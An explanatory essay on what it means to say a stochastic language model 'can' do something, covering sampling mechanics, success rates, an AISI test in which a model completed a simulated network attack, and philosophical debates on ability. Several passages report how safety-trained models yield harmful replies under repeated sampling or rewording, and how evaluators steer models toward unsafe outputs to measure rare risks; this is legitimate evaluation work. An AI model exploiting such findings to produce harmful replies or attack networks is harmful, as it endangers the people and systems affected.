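# What It Means to Say a Stochastic Model Can Do Something

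## How chance enters a language model's output

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. In ordinary use, each piece is chosen partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same task can produce different texts, and one may succeed where the other fails. This complicates capability claims, which are statements that a model can or cannot do something. Companies make such claims when they sell a model, and governments rely on them when they judge how dangerous it is.

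In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a model from the company Anthropic on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. AISI built the simulation with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The results varied even though the model and the task stayed the same, which makes it hard to say whether the model can carry out the attack.

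AISI concluded from its tests that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own. An attacker with only one try would still be unwise to rely on it. Both judgments are reasonable because "can" has several meanings. It might mean only that the model has a nonzero chance of success, or that it has succeeded at least once. People who want to use a model usually mean that it succeeds reliably. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a conditional reading, under which a model can do X if "trying" to do X, in a sense they define for machines, would reliably succeed. Three successes in ten attempts are enough to settle the claim under some of these readings but not others.

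### From scores to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the list of tokens it can produce. Phi-4, for example, has a vocabulary of 100,352 entries, a few of them unused, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). It also has 14 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. For any stretch of text, the weights determine a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit measures how well that token would continue the text.

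Nothing so far is random. The same text and the same weights give the same scores, apart from small rounding effects.

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a formula called the softmax has to turn them into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability *q*ᵢ is

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the provider chooses. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

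Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first has probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 73%. At temperature 0.5, the logits become 4 and 2, and its probability rises to 88%. At temperature 2, they become 1 and 0.5, and its probability falls to 62%. The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature, *T*, so changing the temperature stretches or shrinks that gap but never changes which token is more likely. As *T* approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%. Dividing by zero is undefined, so at "temperature 0" software simply picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy sampling.

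### Truncation and the draw

An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, even those that make no sense in context. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) gives this as a reason that sampling from the full distribution can produce incoherent text. Each bad token is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and the program draws again at every step. If the bad tokens together had a 1% probability at each step, a 500-token answer would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all.

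Truncation removes the unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen limit. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p under the name nucleus sampling. With both methods, the program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If five tokens have probabilities of 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3%, top-k with *k* = 2 keeps the first two and rescales them to about 67 and 33%. Top-p with a limit of 85% keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 75%, and rescales them to about 56, 28 and 17%.

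Holtzman and his co-authors preferred a limit on total probability because the number of sensible continuations changes from one position to the next. After "The capital of France is", one token should get nearly all the probability, while after "She picked up the", hundreds of tokens would make sense. A fixed *k* keeps too many tokens in the first case or too few in the second. Developers also combine the two kinds of control, adjusting the distribution with a temperature and then truncating it.

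To pick one of the remaining tokens, the program lays their probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. Of the three tokens left by top-p above, it takes the first if the number is below 0.56, the second if it is from 0.56 to 0.83, and the third if it is higher.

The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, an arithmetic procedure that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Someone who does not know the seed cannot predict the draw, but whether a draw determined by a seed involves chance in any deeper sense is a separate question. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for serving language models, in which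 users can attach a seed to a request and get the same output again, even at temperatures above 0.

With other software, a seed is often not enough to reproduce an output. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, notes that a rerun with the serving program vLLM can differ even with the same seed. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order of additions inside the model, which shifts the logits very slightly.

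Rounding differences can change a model's output even under greedy sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that one model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The variation in a model's output therefore has two sources in practice, the sampler's random draw and rounding. The draw is intentional, and above temperature 0 it normally causes much more of the variation than rounding does.

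### The weights and the sampler

A language model's weights determine a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a sampler draws one token from it. The phrase "what the model wrote" covers both steps, though anyone running the software can change one without changing the other. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a tool that displays the distribution behind each word of a model's answer. At one position in an answer by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the token that appeared had a probability of 11.76%. Several others were nearly as likely, which a reader could not have known from the finished sentence.

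Holtzman and colleagues had already shown how much the method of choosing tokens matters. They gave GPT-2 Large an opening about unicorns in the Andes, kept the weights the same, and changed only that method. Searching for the most probable continuation soon produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced a passage about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

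Harding and Sharadin take the "M" in "M can do X" to be the function that the weights compute. They treat the sampler and the prompt as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is judging vases. They grant that this choice is largely a convention. It fits how researchers talk, since nobody says that GPT-2 becomes a new model when its temperature changes. But it is awkward because the weights alone only assign scores, so every observed success or failure came from the weights and a sampler together.

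### How one token changes the rest

The sampler adds each token it draws to the text, and the model uses that text to compute the probabilities for the next token. An early draw can therefore change everything that follows. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this in arithmetic. The problem is to add up the divisors of 500, which gives 1,092, and then add up the distinct prime divisors of that number. Since 1,092 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, the answer is 25. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, reached 1,092 correctly and began to factor it. It then wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged and ended with the answer 22.

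To find where such runs go wrong, the researchers cut the text off after each token, had the model finish it 64 times, and counted the right answers. The run could still recover until the stray 7 appeared, after which most continuations failed. They call a token a "cliff" when the share of right answers drops there by clearly more than sampling noise would explain.

They then tested whether the cliffs matter by restarting failed runs just before and just after the first cliff token. On school-level word problems, Llama-3.1-8B got the right answer 60% of the time when restarted before it and 23% when restarted after it. A run can still recover from a cliff. When another small model, Qwen3-4B, worked on a competition problem, its chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16, but rose to 0.80 once it wrote "But wait" and began a correction.

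Larger models have shown the same pattern. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* examines a mathematics problem that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, solved 31% of the time at temperature 1. The report finds single tokens that changed the model's chance of success by at least 20 percentage points.

Not every failure is due to an unlucky draw. Across the seven models that Ko and colleagues studied, between 38 and 82% of the cliff tokens were the model's top-scoring choice, so greedy sampling would have picked them too.

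### Trials and success probabilities

A trial is one run of a model on one task, judged a success or a failure. For a count of successes to mean much, the trials should be independent, so that nothing left over from one affects the next. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on command-line tasks, for example, uses 32 attempts per task, each run in a fresh copy of the environment and graded by a program.

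The success condition is the rule that sorts runs into successes and failures, and changing it can greatly change the success rate. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models three times each on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. A run succeeded only if it met every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule, and 39% of the 2,628 runs did. If the condition had been to meet only the critical goals, whether or not the model broke a safety rule, 80% of the same runs would have succeeded.

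The simulated cockpit is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same end state. Yet in 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (31%), the three runs included both successes and failures. The difference must have come from the models' outputs.

The success probability, written *p*, is the probability that a single trial on a given task succeeds under stated conditions. In principle, it is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that meet the success condition. No one can list all those outputs, so evaluators estimate *p* by running trials and counting successes. The estimate is rough when trials are few. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any *p* from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten. The newer version is probably better at the task, but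 ten attempts per version are weak evidence of improvement.

A success probability applies to a single task, so a benchmark score averaged over many tasks can hide it. A model could score 50% by always solving half the tasks and never the others, or by solving every task half the time. *Blind Spots* points out that pass rates per trial mix up tasks that a model cannot solve with tasks that it solves unreliably. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, separates the two by reporting three passes over 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, never on 20, and once or twice on 13. GPT-6 Luna was right all three times on only 42 questions, and once or twice on 100, the most of any model in the comparison. On this test the leading models are much more consistent than the weak ones, but none is fully consistent.

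The "stated conditions" in the definition are the set-up, which consists of the model and its prompt, sampling settings, tools and budget. In the network attack, the set-up limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. AISI found that the model was still making progress as it neared that limit and expected it to get further with more tokens, so the three successes in ten are a result for Mythos Preview under that limit.

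## "Can" as bare possibility

The weakest thing that "can" might mean is that success is possible. Philosophers call the careful version of this idea the existential analysis of ability, and Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, traces it to Risto Hilpinen, David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer. On this analysis, S can do X if S does X in at least one possible situation that keeps S's nature and circumstances as they are. In symbols, "S can do X" is true in a situation *w* exactly when

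∃*w*′ (*w* R *w*′ and S does X in *w*′)

where R links *w* to every situation that shares certain fixed facts with it. The context of the conversation settles which facts those are. Mandelkern's example is a bird called Flo. If Flo is a penguin, no situation that keeps her body as it is has her flying, so she can't fly. If she is a swallow and nothing is in her way, she can.

An objection to the analysis is that it doesn't distinguish what someone is able to do from what is merely possible for them. Susie, a five-year-old in the same paper, hits the bullseye by luck about once in a thousand throws. Nothing about her arm or the dartboard rules out a bullseye, so the analysis makes "I'm able to hit the bullseye on this throw" true, but few people would agree with her. Kratzer's version ranks the possible situations and counts only the best of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's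 *Abilities* explains, the ranking doesn't help, because a situation in which an unskilled player hits the bullseye is a perfectly good one.

### What is possible for a sampler

It is hard to say exactly which situations are possible in Susie's case, but it is easy for a language model. They are the ones in which the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings stay fixed and only the sampler's random draws vary. "The model can produce this output" then means that the output has a probability above zero.

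Without truncation, every output that fits within the model's length limit passes that test, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability and the product of finitely many positive probabilities is positive. On this reading, GPT-2, which handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, can write any proof or program that fits in the space left after the prompt.

Actual software doesn't quite give every output a nonzero probability. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero, so at temperature 0.1 a token whose logit is 11 below the top one has zero probability. A 64-bit seed also allows only about 2 × 10¹⁹ different sequences of random numbers, so one prompt can produce at most that many different outputs. But when people say GPT-2 can't prove a theorem, they aren't referring to either of these limits.

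### A generator that ignores the question

Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary generator, UNIFORM, that ignores its prompt and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any reply that a language model writes. If bare possibility were enough for ability, UNIFORM would be able to pass the bar exam. They hold that very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, and they conclude that ability requires some degree of reliability.

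With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance that UNIFORM writes one particular 50-token answer is (1/100,000)⁵⁰, or 10⁻²⁵⁰. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ different 50-token texts counted as correct, the chance of writing any of them would be only 10⁻¹⁵⁰. A computer that had run UNIFORM a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ attempts, far too few to expect a correct answer.

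UNIFORM's chances also depend on the wrong thing, the length of the answer rather than the difficulty of the question. They fall as the answer gets longer, so UNIFORM is more likely to give the one-word answer to a hard physics problem than to recite a nursery rhyme.

A defender of the existential analysis might want to exclude freak runs, but can't sensibly identify them by their individual probabilities, because ordinary answers are improbable too. If a capable model gives each token it writes a probability of 50%, a 50-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. A sensible cutoff has to apply to the total probability of all the successful outputs, which is the success probability *p*. But with a cutoff on *p*, "can" means that success is likely enough rather than just possible, and someone has to decide how likely is enough.

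### Truncation and the limits of the possible

Truncation gives some outputs a probability of exactly zero, so some "cannot" claims are true. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 73% and 27%. With top-p at 0.9, the first token alone falls short of the threshold, so the sampler keeps both and the second is possible. With top-p at 0.7, the first token alone reaches the threshold, so the sampler drops the second, and any answer that needs it at that point becomes impossible.

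The weights are the same in both cases, and 27% is not a remote chance. Changing the temperature can make the token possible again. If the 73% and 27% came from a temperature of 1, raising it to 2 changes the split to about 62% and 38%. The first token then no longer reaches the limit of 0.7 by itself, so the second can be sampled.

An output is possible only if truncation keeps each of its tokens at the step where that token is sampled. With top-k at 50, about 10⁸⁵ of the 10²⁵⁰ texts of 50 tokens remain possible, which is a tiny fraction but still far more than anyone could sample.

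At temperature 0.01, the less likely of the two tokens has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and at temperature 0 its probability is zero. On the existential analysis, the model can therefore produce that token at temperature 0.01 but not at temperature 0, even though no experiment could tell the two set-ups apart by their outputs.

One way out is to let the settings vary too and ask whether *any* settings make the output possible. This suits people who identify a model with its weights, as Harding and Sharadin do. But then truncation rules nothing out, and every model regains the absurd abilities of UNIFORM. If we instead fix the seed along with everything else, the only possible output is the one the model actually produces. A claim of bare possibility therefore means little until the speaker states what is fixed, which people who make capability claims rarely do.

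### Forcing an output

A user can also get an unlikely output without relying on chance, by specifying the token choices in the input. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes an interface that, at each step, ranks the candidate tokens by score, keeps the top *k*, and picks the one at the position given in the input. Every text that top-*k* sampling could produce corresponds to some list of positions, so the user can force any such text.

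Someone has to know the information in the list. With *k* = 50, each position takes 6 bits, so a 50-token answer takes 300 bits plus a short header. With a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice takes 17 bits and the answer takes 850. In the extreme case that Sunehag considers, the input contains the finished answer and the system only has to copy it out. An output obtained this way may be evidence of what the user knew rather than of what the model can do.

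Sunehag therefore separates the outputs that an input can force from those that sampling is likely to produce. In one example, two versions of a model answer either 0 or 1, and only 1 is correct. If the input picks the token, both versions answer correctly with the same amount of computation. If they sample, one is right in 1 run out of 10 and the other in 4 out of 10. When a program checks each answer and stops at the first correct one, the weaker version needs up to 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and the stronger one needs up to 5. The existential analysis doesn't distinguish the two versions, although the difference in attempts affects the cost of using them.

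Safety testers face a similar problem when they search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that such a search can find behaviours too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss behaviours that do come up, if the testers search the wrong prompts.

### Rare outputs at the scale of deployment

For some purposes, a small probability is enough to say that a model can do something. Harding and Sharadin grant that people may worry about a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, if there is any situation in which the model exercises it. The worry is reasonable when one bad output matters and the model runs very often.

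Suppose a harmful output has probability ε on each of *n* independent runs. The expected number of harmful outputs is *n*ε, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. That averages one harmful reply a day. The chance of at least one is about 63% on any day and 99.9% over a week. A one-in-a-billion chance has the same effect at a billion queries a day.

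A developer who tested this model with 10,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of seeing the harmful reply even once. If none of the 10,000 runs produced harmful output, the probability of harmful output on each run could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a million runs a day, that would mean 300 harmful replies daily.

The same arithmetic shows why UNIFORM is harmless. At a billion runs a day, an output with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰ turns up 10⁻²⁴¹ times a day on average. The risk depends on the size of *n*ε, so knowing only that ε is above zero is not enough to assess it.

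Real models have harmful outputs in the range that matters. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that this training pushes bad outputs into the tail of the distribution and can't remove them without truncation. Angell and colleagues measured the tail by giving five small models trained this way 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the refusals. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose to 74% and 17.9%.

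Another model judged which replies were harmful, and even a good judge makes mistakes over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies, because even if all its flags there were false, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. Some of the 74% may be due to error, but probably not most of it.

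Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase requests without trying to make harmful replies more likely. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for one rewording of it.

### Estimating what a test is too small to show

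Counting harmful replies is a poor way to measure such small probabilities, because most tests would produce none. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that often produces harmful replies, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original model is 1/5,000 as likely to produce each of them, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000.

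The method can estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples, where simple counting would usually give an estimate of zero. It requires full support, meaning that the unsafe version must give a positive probability to everything the original model might write. It also requires access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

A developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability *p* that each test query brings out a given behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores to estimate how the highest score rises with the logarithm of the number of queries, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

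Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to bring out the behaviour. The chance that at least one of *n* queries does so is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). With 100,000 queries that each have a chance of 1 in 20,000, the total chance is more than 99%.

These forecasts are promising, but they cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the increase in real deployments can be far larger. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model could word the same dangerous instructions in many other ways. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and attackers do so on purpose.

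Rare failures can persist at temperature 0 because the prompts still vary. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study small models that always pick the top-scoring token. They draw inputs at random and ask how often the model picks one particular token, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the token often find none and estimate exactly zero, which makes a rare event look impossible. Another method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice between methods should depend on which error is worse. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures may prefer overestimates, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may not.

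## Whether a lucky success shows an ability

When a model produces a one-in-a-thousand output, the output was certainly possible, but it is less clear whether the model was able to produce it or just got lucky. Philosophers have long argued about the same question for people, mostly with examples involving darts and playing cards. They disagree because two attractive principles conflict.

The first principle, called Success, is that anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it. With ⊨ for "entails", it reads:

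S tries to do X, and S does X ⊨ S can do X

The second principle is that ability requires control, so S can do X only if doing X is substantially up to S. Suppose Susie, the five-year-old who hits one bullseye in a thousand throws, flings a dart and hits the bullseye. The first principle implies that she was able to hit it, because she tried and succeeded, but the second implies that she wasn't, because she had almost no control over where the dart went.

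### Why both principles are attractive

In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan gives two kinds of evidence for Success. The first is that, when a terrible player hits a bullseye by a fluke, it seems right to reason in hindsight that she hit it on that throw, so she was able to hit it on that throw. The second is that "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd, and "I can't, but I might" sounds hardly better. If being unable to do something means that you won't do it, then doing it means that you were able to.

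Claims about future attempts support the view that ability requires control. Someone on a beach who says "I can surf that wave" is making a strong claim, and a small chance of staying upright doesn't make it true. Santorio, in *Ability modals as causal modals*, adds the example of Maria, who will hit a target out of sheer luck. If doing something entails being able to do it, then she is able to hit the target. But her need for sheer luck looks like a reason to deny that she is able to.

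Both sides can agree that ability requires a little control. Susie decides whether to throw, which gives her more control over hitting a bullseye than over whether it rained yesterday. They disagree about whether ability also requires a stronger kind of control, which she lacks.

### One throw and throws in general

Distinguishing specific abilities from general ones resolves some of the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet. She has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. If she were miles from a court with no racquet, she would have only the general ability. Someone can also have a specific ability without the general one. For example, Susie may have been able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm today even though she isn't able to hit bullseyes in general.

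Everyone in the debate agrees that one success doesn't prove a general ability. They disagree about whether it proves a specific ability, the ability to do that thing on that occasion.

A single success can still be good evidence of a general ability. Boylan notes that a bullseye counts against the claim that the thrower is terrible, unless the audience already has good information about her. Suppose that one person in 100 at a pub hits the bullseye half the time, and everyone else hits it once in a thousand throws. A stranger who hits it on the first throw is about 83% likely to be one of the good players. Susie's family, who have watched her miss for years, should barely change their minds if she hits one.

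### Kenny's cases

The best-known objections to Success were published in the 1970s by the British philosopher Anthony Kenny. In one, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime but can't repeat it. Kenny argues that the player hit the bullseye without having the ability to hit it, so doing something doesn't entail being able to do it. But as Mandelkern points out, it's clear only that the player lacks the general ability. Being unable to repeat a throw doesn't show that he was unable to make it the first time.

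In another case, Kenny imagines that he never remembers whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guesses, and gets it right half the time. Each time he guesses right, he argues, he spells the word correctly although he can't spell it. This time he is clearly talking about single occasions. However, "I can't spell 'seize'" normally means that someone doesn't know the spelling, which is again a general matter. Kenny still needs a reason to think he was unable to spell the word when he guessed right.

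The card case is harder to answer. In Mandelkern's version, Alice shuffles an ordinary deck and will draw a card without looking. She needs a heart or a club to win her game, so she is trying to draw a red card and also trying to draw a black one. The argument then goes:

1. Alice will draw a red card or a black card.
2. If she draws a red card, then by Success she can draw a red card.
3. If she draws a black card, then by Success she can draw a black card.
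4. So either she can draw a red card or she can draw a black card.

Kenny would reject the conclusion, because Alice doesn't control the colour and so has neither ability. The first premise is certain and the logic is ordinary, so he would have to give up Success. Kenny also used cards against the idea, found in the existential analysis, that ability is a kind of possibility. If it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black. Yet Kenny can pick a red-or-black card on request, even though he can't pick a red one on request and can't pick a black one on request.

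Boylan makes the problem more vivid with a bad darts player who always hits the board but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top. Suppose the board is divided into a million numbered regions. The dart will land in at least one of them, so if Success is true, there is a particular region that the player can hit on this throw. Such a claim would not be credible coming from this player.

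### Building control into "can"

One response makes control part of the meaning of "can". On Melissa Fusco's account, as Mandelkern summarises it, S can do X if there is a possible course of events in which S's powers make doing X inevitable. Formally, Fusco puts a possibility operator (◇) in front of a necessity operator (□). Susie might hit the bullseye, but her powers don't guarantee it in any possible course of events, so on this account she can't hit it. Other philosophers require only a good enough chance of success.

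These accounts make "Susie can't hit the bullseye" true. This is a problem because it implies that we should be able to say "Susie can't hit the bullseye, but she might", and that sentence is wrong to say.

Santorio avoids the problem by treating control as a presupposition, something speakers take for granted whether they assert a sentence or deny it. Someone who says "Liam has stopped smoking" takes for granted that Liam used to smoke, and so does someone who says "Liam hasn't stopped smoking". On Santorio's view, "Ava is able to hit the target" and "Ava is unable to hit the target" both presuppose that the result depends on Ava rather than on luck or outside help. If it doesn't, neither sentence is true. That explains why nobody can properly say that Susie can't hit the bullseye but might.

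Mandelkern's seminar handout *Probabilities, Free Will* (2024) recounts Santorio's example of outside help. Ben is a mediocre darts player whose friend Camille, a magician, will cast a spell to steer his dart to the target. Ben can't miss, yet it sounds wrong to say that he is able to hit the target. It likewise sounds wrong to say that a language model is able to answer a question when it only copies the answer from its prompt.

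In Boylan's own solution, the truth of an ability claim depends on when someone makes it. Before the throw, it is open whether the dart will hit the bullseye, so "I can hit the bullseye on this throw" is indeterminate (neither true nor false). After a hit, the result is settled, and "I was able to hit it" is true. Success therefore fails for future throws, because "I can hit it" may not yet be true even for a player who will hit the bullseye. But "I can't hit it" is true only if none of the player's options leaves a hit open, so "can't" still entails "won't".

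For Boylan, a coin toss is open in the everyday sense that the coin could land either way, even if the laws of physics and the exact forces on the coin determine the outcome. A sampler's draw is open in the same sense, even though a seed may fix it in advance.

### The chance of being able

Mandelkern thinks that ability doesn't require control, and his evidence is how people talk about the chances of being able to do things. The natural answer to "What is the chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm?" is 0.1%, and it also seems true that she might be able to hit one.

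Neither answer makes sense if ability entails control. By a basic law of probability, a claim can't be more probable than anything it entails. We are sure that Susie lacks control over hitting the bullseye, so the chance that she is able to hit it should be zero. The conflict remains if she is worse at darts, because the chance that she can hit the bullseye still seems to match her success rate, as long as that rate isn't zero.

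The presupposition view gives the wrong answers too. Suppose Liam has never missed a rent payment, and someone asks for the chance that he'll miss another one. The question is baffling because it falsely presupposes that he has missed one before, and if we had to answer, we would say zero. The question about Susie isn't baffling. If we ignore the presupposition, the only claim left on this view is that a bullseye is possible, which is certain. So the view allows an answer of zero or 100%, but not 0.1%.

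Boylan could give a better reply. Philosophers who think that "the coin will land heads" is indeterminate before the toss still have to explain what people mean when they say there is a 50% chance of heads. They could take the 50% to be the chance that the claim will turn out true. Boylan could treat Susie's 0.1% the same way, so the argument from chances is weaker against him than against Fusco.

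Mandelkern uses the same judgments to argue for Success. In all his examples, the chance that someone can do X is at least as high as the chance that they will try to do X and succeed. The law of probability requires this if trying and succeeding entails being able.

They also suggest a different explanation of Kenny's cards. The chance that Alice can draw a red card seems to be 50%, and the same goes for black. Perhaps one of the two claims is true, but we shouldn't assert either because we don't know which. If we apply this explanation to Boylan's dartboard, though, there is some region that the bad player can hit, and his boast is true. In another handout, *Ability vs. control*, Mandelkern (2024) offers a way to soften this result by allowing an "either-or" claim to be true even when neither half is determinately true. That brings him closer to Boylan.

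Mandelkern's evidence is his own intuitions and some informal polling, and people often reason badly about probability. He replies that people usually recognise their mistakes about probability when someone explains them, but nobody has an explanation that would persuade them to give up the 0.1%. His reply is fair, but a proper survey would be more convincing.

Both sides could be right if they mean different things by "ability". The blog post *Ability, control, and chance* argues that the word has a weaker and a stronger reading, and that only the stronger one requires control. Mandelkern doubts that the stronger reading exists for single occasions. If it did, it should be natural to say "There's no chance at all that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye, but she might hit it", and he finds that it isn't. An engineer might well say that a model can't do a task but might fluke it. Such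 remarks are usually about the model's general ability, and everyone agrees that a fluke isn't enough to show that.

### Being able to do something and doing it

Perhaps the 0.1% arises because people asked "What's the chance that Susie can hit the bullseye?" instead answer the easier question of how likely she is to hit it.

To test this, Mandelkern looks for cases where the two chances differ. A basketball coach is choosing one of five players to take a free throw. One of them, Ginger, makes 10% of her free throws, and there is a 20% chance that the coach will pick her. The chance that she will make the free throw is therefore 10% × 20%, or 2%. But if the coach asks an assistant for the chance that Ginger *can* make it, the right answer is 10%.

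Suppose the game is over and Ginger never left the bench. The chance that she made the shot is now zero, but the chance that she was able to make it still seems to be 10%. Mandelkern finds this judgment less clear. One difficulty is that "was able to" in English often implies that the person did the thing. Hindi and French have verb forms that separate the two meanings, so he also consulted speakers of those languages, though only a few. Their judgments matched his.

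He calls the pattern the Agentive Thesis:

Pr(S can do X) = Pr(S does X | S tries to do X)

Here Pr means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "given that". For Ginger, both sides are 10%.

The thesis fits the simple conditional analysis, an old theory of ability usually traced to David Hume. On this analysis, "S can do X" means "If S tries to do X, S will do X". Most philosophers agree that the probability of a simple "if" sentence is normally the probability of its second part given its first. For example, "If I flip this coin, it will land heads" is 50% likely. If "Ginger can make the shot" means "If Ginger tries, she will make the shot", its probability must be 10%. The existential analysis wrongly puts the probability near 100%, because it is practically certain that a successful shot is possible.

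This explanation depends on what "if" means. Some philosophers think an "if" sentence is true only when the first part guarantees the second. On that view, the sentence about the coin has no chance of being true, and neither does the claim that Susie can hit the bullseye. Mandelkern takes this as a reason to reject that view of "if".

### When trying is the wrong way to do it

The simple conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples, and Mandelkern accepts that they refute it. Suppose Susie is in a lift with crossed wires, so that the button for the second floor takes her to the third and the button for the third takes her to the second. If she tries to go to the second floor, she will end up on the third. But she can get to the second floor, because she would arrive there if she tried to go to the third.

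The Agentive Thesis also fails for David, who is almost certainly able to breathe normally for the next five minutes but unlikely to do it if he tries. Trying would make him pay attention to his breathing, which would disrupt it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different kind of counterexample, from Keith Lehrer. A man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets. If he chose to take one he would succeed, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say he can take one. The encyclopedia also considers a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she presumably had the ability to make the putt. A defender of the analysis can answer that she had the general ability and lacked only the specific ability on that occasion.

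Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and Boylan proposed a replacement in 2017, the act conditional analysis:

S can do X if and only if there is some available action Y such that, if S tries to do Y, S does X.

In the lift example, Y is the action of going to the third floor. For David, Y might be playing the piano for a few minutes, which would take his mind off his breathing. If X is itself an available action and no other action would lead to it, the new analysis agrees with the old one. Mandelkern therefore keeps the Agentive Thesis as a default with exceptions.

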